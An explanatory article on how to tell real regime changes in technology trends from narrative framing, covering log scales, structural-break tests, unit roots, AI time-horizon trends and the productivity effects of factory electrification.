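# Telling real regime changes from narrative framing in technology trends

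## What counts as a regime change in a technology trend?

A technology trend is a regular pattern in how some measure of a technology changes over time, such as the price of an hour of light, the number of transistors on a chip, or the length of task that a computer program can finish. Many of these patterns have held for decades, so forecasters extend them into the future. People also often say that a trend has broken, for example because electricity, the shipping container, the internet or a new kind of artificial intelligence (AI) model changed the pace of progress.

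Some of these claims describe a *regime change*, a lasting change in the process that generates a trend, which makes forecasts from the old trend consistently too high or consistently too low. Others come from *narrative framing*, a choice of metric, scale, dates or story that makes a series look broken or unbroken. The two are hard to tell apart, partly because people use the word "break" for several different things.

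### Jumps, slope changes and the process behind them

Suppose a measure of performance starts at 1 and doubles every year. The table shows that trend beside two departures from it, both beginning in year 3.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Jump | 1 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Slope change | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |

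A *jump* is a one-off shift in level, after which the old rate of progress resumes. A *slope change* is a lasting change in the rate of progress. Suppose performance doubles every year and reaches 4 in year 2. In a jump, it rises eightfold in year 3 and then goes back to doubling, so it stays at four times the old trend. In a slope change, it quadruples every year from year 3, so it goes from twice the old trend in year 3 to sixteen times in year 6. Both series reach 64 in year 4, so the level in that year isn't enough to tell them apart.

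Economists have long modelled changes in a trend's level separately from changes in its slope. In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Perron (1989) treated the crash of 1929 as a change in the level of American economic series and the slowdown after 1973 as a change in their slope.

In practice, the jump and the slope change differ in the forecast errors they cause. Suppose a forecaster doubles the latest reading each year. The jump causes one bad forecast (8, when the answer is 32), and after that the method works again. After the slope change, the forecasts are 8, 32 and 128 against outcomes of 16, 64 and 256. Each forecast is half the true value, and such a run of errors in the same direction indicates a regime change.

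Even after a jump, a forecaster who expects the series to return to its old trend line will keep making forecasts that are too low by a factor of four. This kind of failure is common. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) concludes that structural breaks, especially shifts in level, ruin forecasts, while a wrong model by itself rarely does.

A slope change on a chart does not prove that the process changed. Suppose a technology's growth rate rises by one percentage point every year, from 10% to 11% to 12% and so on. Growth averages 14.5% in the first decade and 24.5% in the second, so two straight lines will fit the record well with a bend at year ten, even though the growth rate rose by the same one point that year as in every other. Formal break tests have the same problem. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*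 (Vera-Valdés, 2026) proves that such a test, given enough data from a smoothly accelerating series, will reject "no break" and report a date for one.

### The log scale, and "more progress in two years than ever before"

Steady percentage growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor each year, so its value after *t* years is A(1 + g)^t, where A is the starting value and g the growth rate. The logarithm of this value is log A + t·log(1 + g), which is a straight line in *t*. Steady growth therefore looks straight on a *log scale*, an axis on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. A jump appears as a step between two parallel lines, and a slope change appears as a kink.

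On a linear axis, the same steady growth looks flat and then bends sharply upward, and the position of the bend depends on where the chart ends. A series growing 50% a year is at a tenth of its final height 5.7 years before the chart's last date, whatever that date is. A chart that ends in 2015 therefore seems to take off around 2009, but if the same series is extended to 2025, it seems to take off around 2019.

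The verbal version of this mistake is more common. The claim that there has been "more progress in the last two years than in all of history" can be true of steady growth, so it is not evidence of a break. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 50% a year reaches 506 by year 4 and 1,139 by year 6. It gains 633 in the last two years, compared with 406 in the four years before. The same is true at every date, because two years of this growth multiply the quantity by 2.25, so five-ninths of its current value was added in the last two years. Any steady growth rate above about 41% a year, enough to double the quantity in two years, gives the same result.

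The physicist Albert Bartlett made the point about energy in the 1970s, in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*. He used the story of the chessboard with one grain of wheat on the first square and twice as many on each square as on the one before. Each square holds one more grain than all the earlier squares combined. American demand for electric power was then expected to double in 10 to 12 years, so the country would use about as much electricity in that time as in the industry's whole history. Demand doubles that quickly when it grows by only 7% a year.

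*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes exponential growth as explosive "because each doubling brings as much growth as the entire previous history combined." This is true of every doubling in an exponential trend, so it isn't evidence that the trend has changed.

### Other ways to imitate a break

Changing the metric can make steady progress appear to speed up or slow down. Suppose a factory halves its share of faulty parts every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Progress appears to slow down if we plot the share of good parts, which rises from 90% to 95% to 97.5%. It appears to speed up if we plot the number of good parts per faulty one, which rises from 9 to 19 to 39. The measuring instrument can also change while the metric keeps the same name. *Changepoint Detection* (2021), an analysis of the long Central England temperature record, notes that a new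 instrument may shift the level of a series without altering its long-term slope. The readings can therefore jump even when the temperature has not.

The choice of dates can be just as misleading. If a series grows 10% a year but one reading falls 20% below trend, a chart that starts at that reading shows growth of 18.5% a year over the next three years. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because a low point is a natural place to start a story of recovery.

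The debate over whether global warming has accelerated is an unusually well documented example. One team, using data to 2023, found that a recent surge in warming was not yet detectable. Another, using data to 2024, reported acceleration with over 98% confidence. The results differed partly because 2023 and 2024 were very hot and partly because the teams used different methods. Vera-Valdés varied the start of the record between 1955 and 1980 and found that the choice affected which temperature datasets showed significant acceleration. If start dates matter in a monthly series more than fifty years long, they surely matter for technologies with a dozen data points.

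Some claims of a regime change come from switching from a measure of an input to a measure of an outcome. Suppose a machine's capability rises with the square of its computing power, and computing power doubles every two years. Capability then quadruples every two years. A writer who charts computing power up to 2020 and capability afterwards will see growth speed up in 2020, even though neither trend changed. In a milder form of this, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* compares AI capability, which it takes to double about every seven months, with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistor counts describe a component and the AI figure describes work done, so the comparison cannot show that either trend has changed.

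The last case is the joining of S-curves. Performance often improves slowly while engineers master a new technology, then quickly as researchers and money arrive, then slowly again as it nears its limits or firms turn elsewhere. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) sets out this standard account before testing it. The simplest formula for an S-curve is the logistic curve, y = K/(1 + e^(−rt)), where K is the ceiling. Its percentage growth rate is r(1 − y/K). At a tenth of the ceiling, the curve still grows at 90% of its original rate and is hard to tell from an exponential. At half the ceiling, the inflection point, the growth rate has halved.

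When a second technology takes over as the first one flattens, a chart that starts late in the first curve shows stagnation followed by a surge, but one that starts much earlier, with a single line drawn along both curves, shows steady progress.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, apply this idea to 15 leading AI models. They use the time horizon devised by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. METR had found that the time horizon doubled every seven months since 2019. Ge and colleagues instead multiply two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning, in which models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They put the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account,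 the main source of growth shifts from base models to reasoning halfway through the apparent exponential, which ends when the gains from reasoning fade.

The fit is weak support. Ge and colleagues score their curves by squared error in the raw time horizon, so a 10% miss on a model with a two-hour horizon weighs 14,400 times as much as a 10% miss on a model with a one-minute horizon. The newest few models therefore determine which curve scores best. METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, which weights the two misses equally. Ge and colleagues warn that some of the fits are not directly comparable, and they present their work as a sign of how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a forecast of their own.

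### How a description can hide a break

A sceptic who plots a long record on a log scale can make the opposite mistake and miss a real change. Suppose a technology improves by 10% a year for thirty years and then by 20% a year for three. Its doubling time falls from 7.3 years to 3.8, which is a large change. But average growth over the full 33 years is 10.9%, and a single straight line will look like a fair summary. If the new rate lasts, a ten-year forecast based on the average rate will be too low by a factor of 2.2.

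Broad indexes and smoothing can both hide a break in a trend. If one of ten equally weighted components in an index doubles its growth from 10% to 20% while the others stay at 10%, the index's growth rises only from 10% to 11%. Someone who wants to deny a break can usually find an index broad enough to hide it. Similarly, one year after growth switches from 10% to 20%, its five-year average is only 12%.

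Professional forecasters have made this mistake. Jennifer Castle and David Hendry give an example in the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?* After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, published five-year productivity forecasts twice a year and kept assuming that growth would return to its pre-2008 rate, which it did not. Drawn on one chart, the forecasts rise above the actual series like a hedgehog's spines. Castle and Hendry add that the shift in trend around 2011 is obvious now but was unclear at the time. Each forecast was therefore defensible when it was made, and only the repeated errors in the same direction showed that the trend had changed.

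### Why the stories spread anyway

Whether a claimed break becomes famous has little to do with whether it is real. In *Narrative Economics* (2019), the economist Robert Shiller models the spread of popular stories about the economy with the equations epidemiologists use for disease. The number of people telling a story changes at the rate cSI − rI, where S is the number who have not yet heard it, I is the number telling it, c measures how contagious it is, and r measures how fast people lose interest. The story spreads as long as cS is larger than r. The equation has no term for data on the technology, which matter only if they make people more or less eager to repeat the story, and Shiller argues that the truth is often not enough to stop a false one. The model is an analogy, but it implies that a story's popularity is poor evidence that it is true, though not that popular stories are false.

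In *Tracing a data factoid*, the statistician Thomas Lumley (2016) traced a tweet saying that 90% of the world's data was created in the last 12 months. It came from a news article that credited a research firm and gave no method. IBM had long been saying the same of the last two years, and people were already debating that version in 2012. The two-year claim could have stayed true, because when a stock grows tenfold every two years, 90% of it is always less than two years old. But the slip from two years to 12 months raises the implied annual growth rate from 216% to 900%, and no new measurement seems to have prompted it.

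Stories about technology have a standard plot, which the research company Gartner sells as the hype cycle. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) summarises it as a peak, a disappointment and a recovery of expectations. In 2024 The Economist checked this sequence against where Gartner had placed technologies on the cycle in the past, and estimated that maybe a fifth go through all of it. Of those that reach the disappointment stage, six in ten never recover.

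Expectations also differ from performance. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) declared that generative AI "has passed the Peak of Inflated Expectations" because most investment had yet to produce the business value people expected. 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment* dates the report to June and places it in "a growing chorus" of similar judgments from banks and research firms. OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September. Gartner may have been right about expectations and returns, but neither shows whether the models were improving faster or slower than before.

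### What a testable claim has to state

A claim of regime change needs a metric, with its unit and scale, and a date. A date that comes from outside the series, such as a product release, supports the claim better than one picked because the line seems to bend there.

A claimed regime change must also explain the data better than a *null model*, which assumes that the old pattern continued. A smooth curve may be the wrong null model. Sood and colleagues compared forecasting models on 25 technologies, from lamps to car batteries, and found that a model of flat periods and sudden steps predicted better than the usual smooth curves. A technology that stands still for four years and then doubles has improved by an average of 19% a year. If it has always moved this way, the doubling is not a regime change. The null model also needs specific numbers, because a loosely stated one can be made to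 fit almost any outcome after the fact. For example, some versions of Moore's law have a doubling every 18 months and others every year. Sood and colleagues point out that over ten years these give improvements of 100 times and more than 1,000 times.

Finally, a claim of regime change should specify what future data would count against it. Most claims lack this. Suppose someone claims that a measure that used to double every seven months now doubles in half that time. Over the next year, the measure would grow 3.3-fold on the old trend and nearly 11-fold on the new one. The midpoint on a log scale is about sixfold, so the person making the claim can say in advance that a fourfold rise would favour the old trend. Ge and colleagues come close to this standard with their two S-curves, whether or not the curves fit well. They name the metric, give dates and compare their curves with METR's exponential.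 Both inflection points are now in the past, so if time horizons have kept doubling every seven months since June 2026, that counts against the curves.

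## How do statistical tests find a break, and what misleads them?

A break test compares two models of the same data series. In the null model, the parameters, such as the average growth rate, stay the same throughout. In the alternative, they change at some date. The alternative always fits at least as well because it has more parameters to adjust, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. These methods are called *breakpoint analysis*. Hansen (2001), who applies them to American labour productivity in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, dates the main advances to the previous fifteen years.

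### A date named in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published the simplest test in 1960. It needs a candidate date. The analyst fits the model to the whole series and adds up the squared errors, S, then fits it separately before and after the date, which gives S₁ and S₂. The test statistic is

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)]

where n is the number of observations and k the number of parameters that may change. The top line is the improvement in fit per added parameter, and the bottom line is the noise that remains. The 5% threshold is the value that F exceeds in only 5% of series that have no break.

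When the only parameter is an average, the formula reduces to F = d²/(s²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), where d is the difference between the two averages, s is the standard deviation around them, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observations on each side. Suppose annual growth averages 1.5% for ten years and 2.7% for the next ten, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Then F = 1.44/0.2 = 7.2. With twenty observations and a break date chosen in advance, the 5% threshold is 4.4, so this counts as a break. If there were no break, an F this large would turn up about 1.5% of the time.

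The example uses growth rates because this test looks for a shift in average growth. A slope change on a log scale is such a shift, while a jump shows up as unusual growth in a single year.

The Chow test assumes that the errors are independent from one year to the next, equally variable on both sides of the proposed break date, and roughly normal. It also assumes that the analyst chose the date without looking at the series, which is the assumption people violate most often.

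A significant result is weak evidence that the break happened on the date tested. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, simulated 200 observations with a shift in level after the 100th. The F statistic was 377 at the true date, 13.0 at the 50th observation and 11.2 at the 150th, all significant at the 1% level, so the test would have seemed to confirm either wrong date for someone who had chosen it in advance.

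Chow also proposed a forecasting version of his test, which fits the model to the early data and checks whether it predicts the later data. In Zivot's simulated series, this version easily detected the break when the model was fitted to the first 100 observations, but missed it when the model was fitted to the first 175, because those already included the break.

### A date found by searching

Usually someone sees a bend in a chart and then tests for a break there. In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed a more honest method, which is to compute the F statistic at every candidate date and keep the largest. For about thirty years nobody knew how large that value had to be to count as evidence of a break. *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends* (Stock, 1994) explains that the standard theory fails because a series with no break has no break date, so one of the quantities being estimated does not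 exist under the null model.

Donald Andrews worked out the theory and published a table of thresholds in 1993, so economists call this the Quandt-Andrews test. His corrected table, in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (2003), gives a 5% threshold of 8.68 for one parameter when the search covers the middle 70% of the sample. If the largest F in the worked example is 7.2, the break fails the test at the 5% level but narrowly passes at the 10% level, where the threshold is 7.12.

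Many texts still give the 5% threshold as 8.85, from the 1993 table. The new table gives a different value because Andrews used 100,000 simulation runs for it, compared with 10,000 for the old one. The actual error in the old table affected only models with eight changing parameters, where a test that should have given false alarms 5% of the time gave them 8.4% of the time.

The threshold is higher because a search tests many dates, and each test can produce a false alarm. A search over the middle 70% of twenty years covers 15 candidate dates. If the 15 tests were independent, and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 54%. The tests are not independent, because neighbouring dates split the data in nearly the same way, but false alarms are still common. In a long series with no break, the biggest F in the search exceeds the threshold for a single date about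 40% of the time. Raising the threshold to 8.68 reduces that to 5%.

The higher threshold for a searched date also makes real breaks harder to detect. If growth rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, the F statistic at the true date would pass 4.4, the threshold for a date chosen in advance, in about seven samples in ten of this length. It would pass 8.68, the threshold for a searched date, in only about four. A forecaster who writes down a date before the data arrive therefore has a much better chance of confirming a real change, and a search that finds no break is weak evidence that nothing changed.

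The thresholds come from large-sample theory, and twenty observations is a small sample. Stock reports that many break tests give too many false alarms even with 100 observations. The table also does not cover a straight line fitted to the level of a series over time, because the theory behind it excludes explanatory variables that trend, such as time. This is another reason to test growth rates.

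### Trimming and the latest data

The search leaves out the ends of the sample because an average of two or three observations is very noisy. The usual rule, *trimming*, drops 15% at each end, which in the example is the first three and last three years.

Searching nearer the ends raises the threshold for every date. In the Andrews table, the 5% threshold is 8.28 with 20% trimming, 9.11 with 10% and 9.71 with 5%. Testing only the midpoint lowers it to 3.79. Some statisticians use tests with no trimming, but Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, judge that these usually perform poorly in samples of realistic size.

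Late breaks are hard to find even inside the permitted range. A shift at the midpoint of the twenty years must be 1.3 percentage points to reach 8.68, but a shift with only three years of data after it must be 1.8 percentage points.

This matters for current technologies. In a monthly series from January 2019 to December 2026, 15% of the sample is about 14 months, so the standard search stops at about September 2025. A large enough change after that date may still push F past the threshold, but the test will date the break too early. The statement "the test found no break this year" is therefore meaningless under the usual settings.

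### Several breaks, and model choice by BIC

A test for a single break can fail when a series has two. Suppose growth averages 1.5% for ten years, 3.5% for the next ten and 1.5% for the last ten, again with a standard deviation of 1. The best single split gives an F of only about 4, because it compares one slow decade with twenty years that include both fast and slow growth. A test that allows two breaks gives an F of about 13.

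In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to any number of breaks. With m breaks there are m + 1 regimes, each with its own parameters, and the procedure picks the break dates that minimize the total squared error. A series of n observations contains at most n(n + 1)/2 possible segments, or 210 for twenty annual observations, so the computer can calculate each segment's error once and then find the best way to join them. Trying every combination of dates would soon become impossible. The analyst again has to trim, by setting a minimum length for each regime.

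Choosing the number of breaks is harder. *Least Squares with Breakpoints*, a page in the EViews software manual, describes one method, which tests the whole series for one break, splits it there, and tests each piece again until no test finds another break. Casini and Perron warn that testing for one more break at a time often stops too early. They recommend running a "double maximum" test before counting the breaks. This test compares no breaks with any number up to a limit, such as five.

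Break tests can mislead in two ways on technology data. Casini and Perron note that finding breaks one at a time can give wrong dates when the series is a linear trend. The standard Bai-Perron method lets the level and slope change together, or the level alone, but the software firm Estima warns that it cannot handle a line that changes slope without jumping. Most people mean this kind of change when they say progress has sped up. A test for it needs to model two joined lines or use growth rates.

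The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) offers another way to choose. For models with normal errors it is

BIC = n ln(S/n) + p ln n

where p is the number of estimated parameters. The first term rewards fit, the second penalises complexity, and the model with the lowest value wins. In the twenty-year example, S is 25.2 without a break and 18 with one. The no-break model has one parameter, and its BIC is 7.6. The model with a break has three, two averages and a date, and its BIC is 6.9. So BIC accepts a break that the Quandt-Andrews test rejects at the 5% level. If the analyst forgets to count the date as a parameter, the margin grows from 0.7 to 3.7 and the evidence looks strong.

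Choosing a model by BIC does not control the rate of false positives. BIC only ranks the candidate models against each other, so one will rank first even if all of them are wrong. In simulations that Casini and Perron cite, sequential tests chose the number of breaks better than information criteria did.

### Random walks and the dispute over unit roots

All of this assumes that the errors have no long memory, which may not be true of many economic and technological series. In a *random walk with drift*, this year's value is last year's value, plus a constant, plus a random shock. The constant gives the series a trend, but the series doesn't tend to return to any particular line after a shock. Economists say such a series has a *unit root*.

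Suppose a technology improves by 10% a year on average, with random shocks of about 10 percentage points. If the shocks fade within the year, the technology is typically about 10 points from its trend line. If they are permanent, it is typically about 32 points away after ten years (10 times the square root of ten) and drifts further with time. On a chart, this drift looks like a series of eras with different slopes.

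Break tests on levels make the same mistake. Nunes, Kuan and Newbold (1995) proved in *Spurious Break* that when a series has a unit root and no break, the standard estimate of the break date can land near the middle of the sample. Nunes, Newbold and Kuan (1996) showed in *Spurious number of breaks* that BIC finds too many breaks in such a series. They suggest that BIC can stand in for what a person would conclude by looking at the graph. If so, people who look for breaks in charts of such series will also see too many.

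The opposite mistake is also possible. Fitting a single straight line to a bent trend leaves V-shaped errors, with long runs on one side of the line, and a standard test misclassifies these as a random walk. Perron argued this in 1989. Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser had concluded in 1982 that 13 of 14 long American economic series had unit roots. After allowing for a fall in level at the crash of 1929, Perron rejected the unit root in ten of those 13. On this view, the economy normally returns to its trend, and only the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil shock had lasting effects.

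Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews replied in 1992 that Perron's break dates were not really chosen in advance, since everyone knew about 1929 from its effect on the data. They searched for the break date least favourable to a unit root and raised the threshold for rejecting one to allow for the search. The evidence then supported Perron in only three series: real output, nominal output and industrial production. Robin Lumsdaine and David Papell later allowed for two breaks and found support in five. Byrne and Perman (2006) tabulate the results in *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks*.

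| Study | Breaks allowed | Choice of date | Series with a unit root | Series that return to trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and Plosser, 1982 | 0 | none | 13 | 1 |
| Perron, 1989 | 1 | from history | 3 | 10 |
| Zivot and Andrews, 1992 | 1 | by search | 10 | 3 |
| Lumsdaine and Papell, 1997 | 2 | by search | 8 | 5 |

The last three rows cover only the 13 disputed series. Zivot and Andrews rejected the unit root in three series using thresholds simulated for samples as long as the actual series. With large-sample thresholds, they would have rejected it in six.

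More tests of this kind probably could not settle the matter. The null model in the Zivot-Andrews test is a random walk without a break, so a rejection may only mean that the series is a random walk with a break. *Spurious rejections by Perron tests* (Kim, Leybourne and Newbold, 1999) showed that Perron's test can reject a unit root that is really there if it allows for a break at the wrong date, or for one break when there were two. This happens over a wider range of break dates than it does with a test that ignores breaks. As more breaks are allowed, a trend with breaks also becomes harder to distinguish from a random walk, since a trend that shifts every year is a random walk.

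If a series returns to its trend, a forecaster should expect an unusually good year to fade, but if it is a random walk, the forecast should start from the latest value. A century of output data is not enough to tell which is true, so a dozen data points on a new technology are certainly too few.

A break test can sometimes avoid the question of whether shocks are permanent. In a random walk with drift, the yearly changes are independent, so a test on growth rates remains valid. If the series instead returns to a trend, the test loses power, because a high year tends to produce a high growth rate followed by a low one. Casini and Perron describe two tests from 2009 that work in both cases. One takes a weighted average of a test on levels and a test on changes. The other estimates how persistent the shocks are and treats them as permanent if the estimate is close enough to full persistence.

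### Correlated errors, revisions and smooth curves

Temporary shocks can also mislead the test. If a good year makes the next year more likely to be good, ten years of data hold less information than ten independent years. When the correlation between one year and the next is ρ and fades geometrically over longer gaps, the variance of a long average is larger by a factor of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.3 the factor is 1.86. Dividing by it cuts the F statistic in the worked example from 7.2 to 3.9, below even the threshold for a break date named in advance.

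Statistical packages offer corrections for correlated errors, but these depend on an estimate of the correlation, and a short series gives a poor one. Casini and Perron report that the tests can still give the wrong rate of false alarms when errors are strongly correlated, and suggest simulating the threshold from the data instead. Analysts also introduce some correlation themselves when they use moving averages, because two neighbouring five-year averages share four years of data. A series of record scores has a similar problem, because one outstanding result stays in the series until another beats it.

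Data revisions can create or remove a break. If statisticians lower average growth in the second decade of the example from 2.7% to 2.4%, F falls from 7.2 to 4.05 and the break disappears under either threshold. Claims about a recent break rest on the latest figures, which are usually revised most.

Smooth acceleration is harder to rule out because something really has changed, and Vera-Valdés showed that it can pass for a break. If growth in the twenty-year example rises by 0.12 points every year, F at the midpoint is about 6.4, close to the 7.2 from a real step. Zivot gives a more extreme case, a simulated relationship whose slope drifts at random in every period. The largest F was 113, and the test put the break at observation 77 of 200, where nothing special had happened.

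To avoid mistaking gradual change for a break, an analyst can fit a model with a steadily rising growth rate and compare it with the step model by BIC, or use a model in which the shift takes time. Byrne and Perman describe one in which the completed share of the shift is 1 − exp(−θ(t − T + 1)) from its starting date T. A large θ gives a sudden break. With θ = 0.2, the shift is 18% complete in the first period and 55% complete in the fourth. New technologies spread over years, so a gradual shift is often the more natural assumption, although analysts can rarely distinguish it from a step in a short series.

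### Cause and persistence

A break test uses only a series and its dates, so it cannot identify a cause. Anything else that changed at about the same time would explain the break equally well. The date of the break is often uncertain too. Casini and Perron report that the usual confidence intervals for a break date are too narrow when the break is small. A method with more accurate coverage can return an interval as long as the whole sample. If the interval spans ten years, a technology's arrival within it is weak evidence that the technology caused the break, since a dozen other events probably fall within it as well. Identifying the cause requires a comparison with places, firms or products that the technology did not reach, or reached later.

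The test also cannot show that a change will last, because it only compares averages before and after a date within the sample. Three fast years at the end of a series look the same whether they begin a regime change or are a temporary burst. Stock tested whether several measures of the American money supply had a stable relationship with output between 1960 and 1992. Only M2, a broad measure, passed, and Stock warned that stability in the sample did not guarantee stability afterwards.

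The same caution applies after a test finds a break, because a trend that has broken once can break again. Stock points out that a forecaster who treats the break as a one-time event will understate the uncertainty of any long forecast.

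## Did electrification change the pace of productivity growth?

In the early twentieth century American factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, and in the 1920s their productivity grew several times faster than before. The best-known account of the link is *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a short 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. In History News Network's retelling of the argument, power stations were running in New York and London by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. In David's account, factories gained little from electricity until they stopped using it to turn the old shafts and belts, gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the work, which took until the 1920s. David was writing when computers had spread widely but productivity growth was still slow, and the history was a reason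 to think that the gains from computers could also take time.

The popular story combines three claims: productivity growth changed pace, the change came about forty years after the first power stations, and electricity caused it. The evidence that the pace changed is much stronger than the evidence for the date or the cause.

### From shafts to motors

David's mechanism draws on the work of Warren Devine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes how one engine drove a steam-powered factory by turning metal shafts that ran the length of each floor under the ceiling. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole plant.

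Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with a motor and changed nothing else. In the 1890s some moved to *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant at Schenectady had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, about 120 feet per motor. The last stage was *unit drive*, with a motor on every machine. A few manufacturers used it before 1900, but Devine judges that it became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War.

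Electrification benefited factories more by changing their layout than by saving energy. With unit drive, managers could arrange machines in the order the work was done, run cranes where the shafts had been, and extend a building without stopping production. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports and found that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. The energy savings were too small to explain a productivity boom. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of total costs.

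Devine had to infer when factories adopted unit drive, because nobody collected comprehensive data on it. He relied on debates in engineering journals, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities. One statistic also supports his inference, which is that factories' power capacity per unit of capital hardly changed between 1889 and 1919, then rose by 36% in the 1920s. Unit drive could explain the rise. Each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, so unit drive often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive.

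### Was there a break?

The answer depends on the metric. The table combines Devine's figures with estimates of *total factor productivity* (TFP) from *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017). TFP growth is the output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Growth rates are percentages per year.

| Period | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour, manufacturing | TFP, manufacturing | TFP, private economy |
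|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | under 5% to 25% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1909–1919 | 25% to 53% | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 1919–1929 | 53% to 78% | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| 1929–1941 | – | 2.0 (to 1937) | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Electricity's share of power rose by 20 to 28 percentage points in each decade, with no break in trend in the 1920s. It rose most in the 1910s, the worst decade for productivity growth. The share is also a poor guide to how much work electricity did, because a plant that moved from group to unit drive multiplied its electric horsepower while running the same machines.

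Labour productivity growth in manufacturing clearly changed, but most of the change was a ten-year burst, and growth afterwards was only somewhat faster than before. Devine gives growth of 1.3% a year before 1919 and an average of 3.1% from then until 1953. The later average combines 5.4% in the 1920s with 2.1% from then on. Output per hour was 51% above the old trend by 1929 and 82% above it by 1953.

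By contrast, TFP growth in the whole private economy rose less, but the rise lasted. Growth increased by only one percentage point in the 1920s, because manufacturing made up about a quarter of the economy. It then reached 1.9% a year in 1929–41, 2.0% in 1948–60 and 2.2% in 1960–73, before falling to 0.5%. A forecast that extended the 1899–1919 rate would have been too low for half a century, so this counts as a regime change.

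The most striking evidence is output per unit of capital in manufacturing, which fell by half between 1879 and 1919 and then rose by 52% in ten years. A log scale can change how large a shift in pace looks, but this reversal would appear on any scale.

Economists disagree about how fast productivity grew in the 1930s. The economic historian Alexander Field argued in 2003 that the decade was the most technologically progressive of the century. In the older data he used, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by about 2.3% a year from 1929 to 1941. Bakker and colleagues get 1.9%, mainly because they count a better-educated workforce as an input, while the older data left most of the gain from education in TFP.

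Field later added a correction for unemployment, arguing that idle capacity still held productivity down in 1941. In his regression, each extra point of unemployment lowers TFP by 0.92%. Unemployment was 9.9% in 1941 and 3.8% in 1948, so at the 1948 rate, TFP in 1941 would have been 5.6% higher, which adds 0.47 points a year to growth over the twelve years to 1941. Bakker and colleagues reply that the 9.9% includes people in government relief jobs. Without them, the rate is 6.0% and the correction shrinks to 0.17 points a year, and Bakker and colleagues doubt that even this is justified. Only a correction as large as Field's would put TFP growth in the 1930s back ahead of the 1960s. In the published version of their paper, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019) call Field's ranking unlikely.

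On both sets of estimates, though, TFP in the whole economy grew faster in the 1930s than in the 1920s, while Bakker and colleagues find that its growth in manufacturing halved. If factory motors had been the main cause of the economy's faster growth, TFP growth in the whole economy should have slowed when it slowed in manufacturing.

### When did it come?

The productivity figures come from benchmark years about a decade apart, so they cannot be used to date a break within a decade. The year 1919 is also an awkward starting point, because the First World War had only just ended. Bakker and colleagues count 25 cases in which an industry's TFP fell over one of their four periods, 13 of them in 1909–19, and suggest that the war may be responsible for those 13.

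If the war pushed the 1919 figures below trend, part of the boom that followed was a recovery. Averaging growth over 1909–29 removes this distortion. Manufacturing TFP grew by 0.7% a year in 1899–1909, about 2.35% in 1909–29 and 2.3% in 1929–41. On this reading, growth rose some time after 1909 and stayed up, with no special burst in the 1920s. Four observations are far too few for a break test to distinguish this lasting rise from a 1920s burst.

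Local data are more informative about timing. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, compared industries across large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Hydroelectric stations produced cheap power but at first could not send it far. If electricity raised productivity, industries that used a lot of power should have pulled ahead of other industries by more in counties near a station than in counties far from one. For each year, the team estimated

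Δlog(y) = γ × (energy intensity × proximity) + industry effect + county effect + error

where Δlog(y) is the growth in labour productivity since 1890, energy intensity is the industry's use of power per unit of output in 1890, and proximity records whether a station stood within 70 km. The industry effect removes anything that helped an industry everywhere, and the county effect removes anything that helped all of a county's industries, such as a good river. The coefficient γ measures the extra gain where a power-hungry industry had a station nearby.

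By 1900, being near a power station had raised productivity in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use by 4% relative to one at the 25th. By 1920 the gap was about 11%, and it stayed there until 1940. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries nationally, without accounting for location, they found no gain until 1930, which matches the traditional story. They conclude that most factories were held back by a lack of access to cheap power, not by the time their managers needed to learn how to use it.

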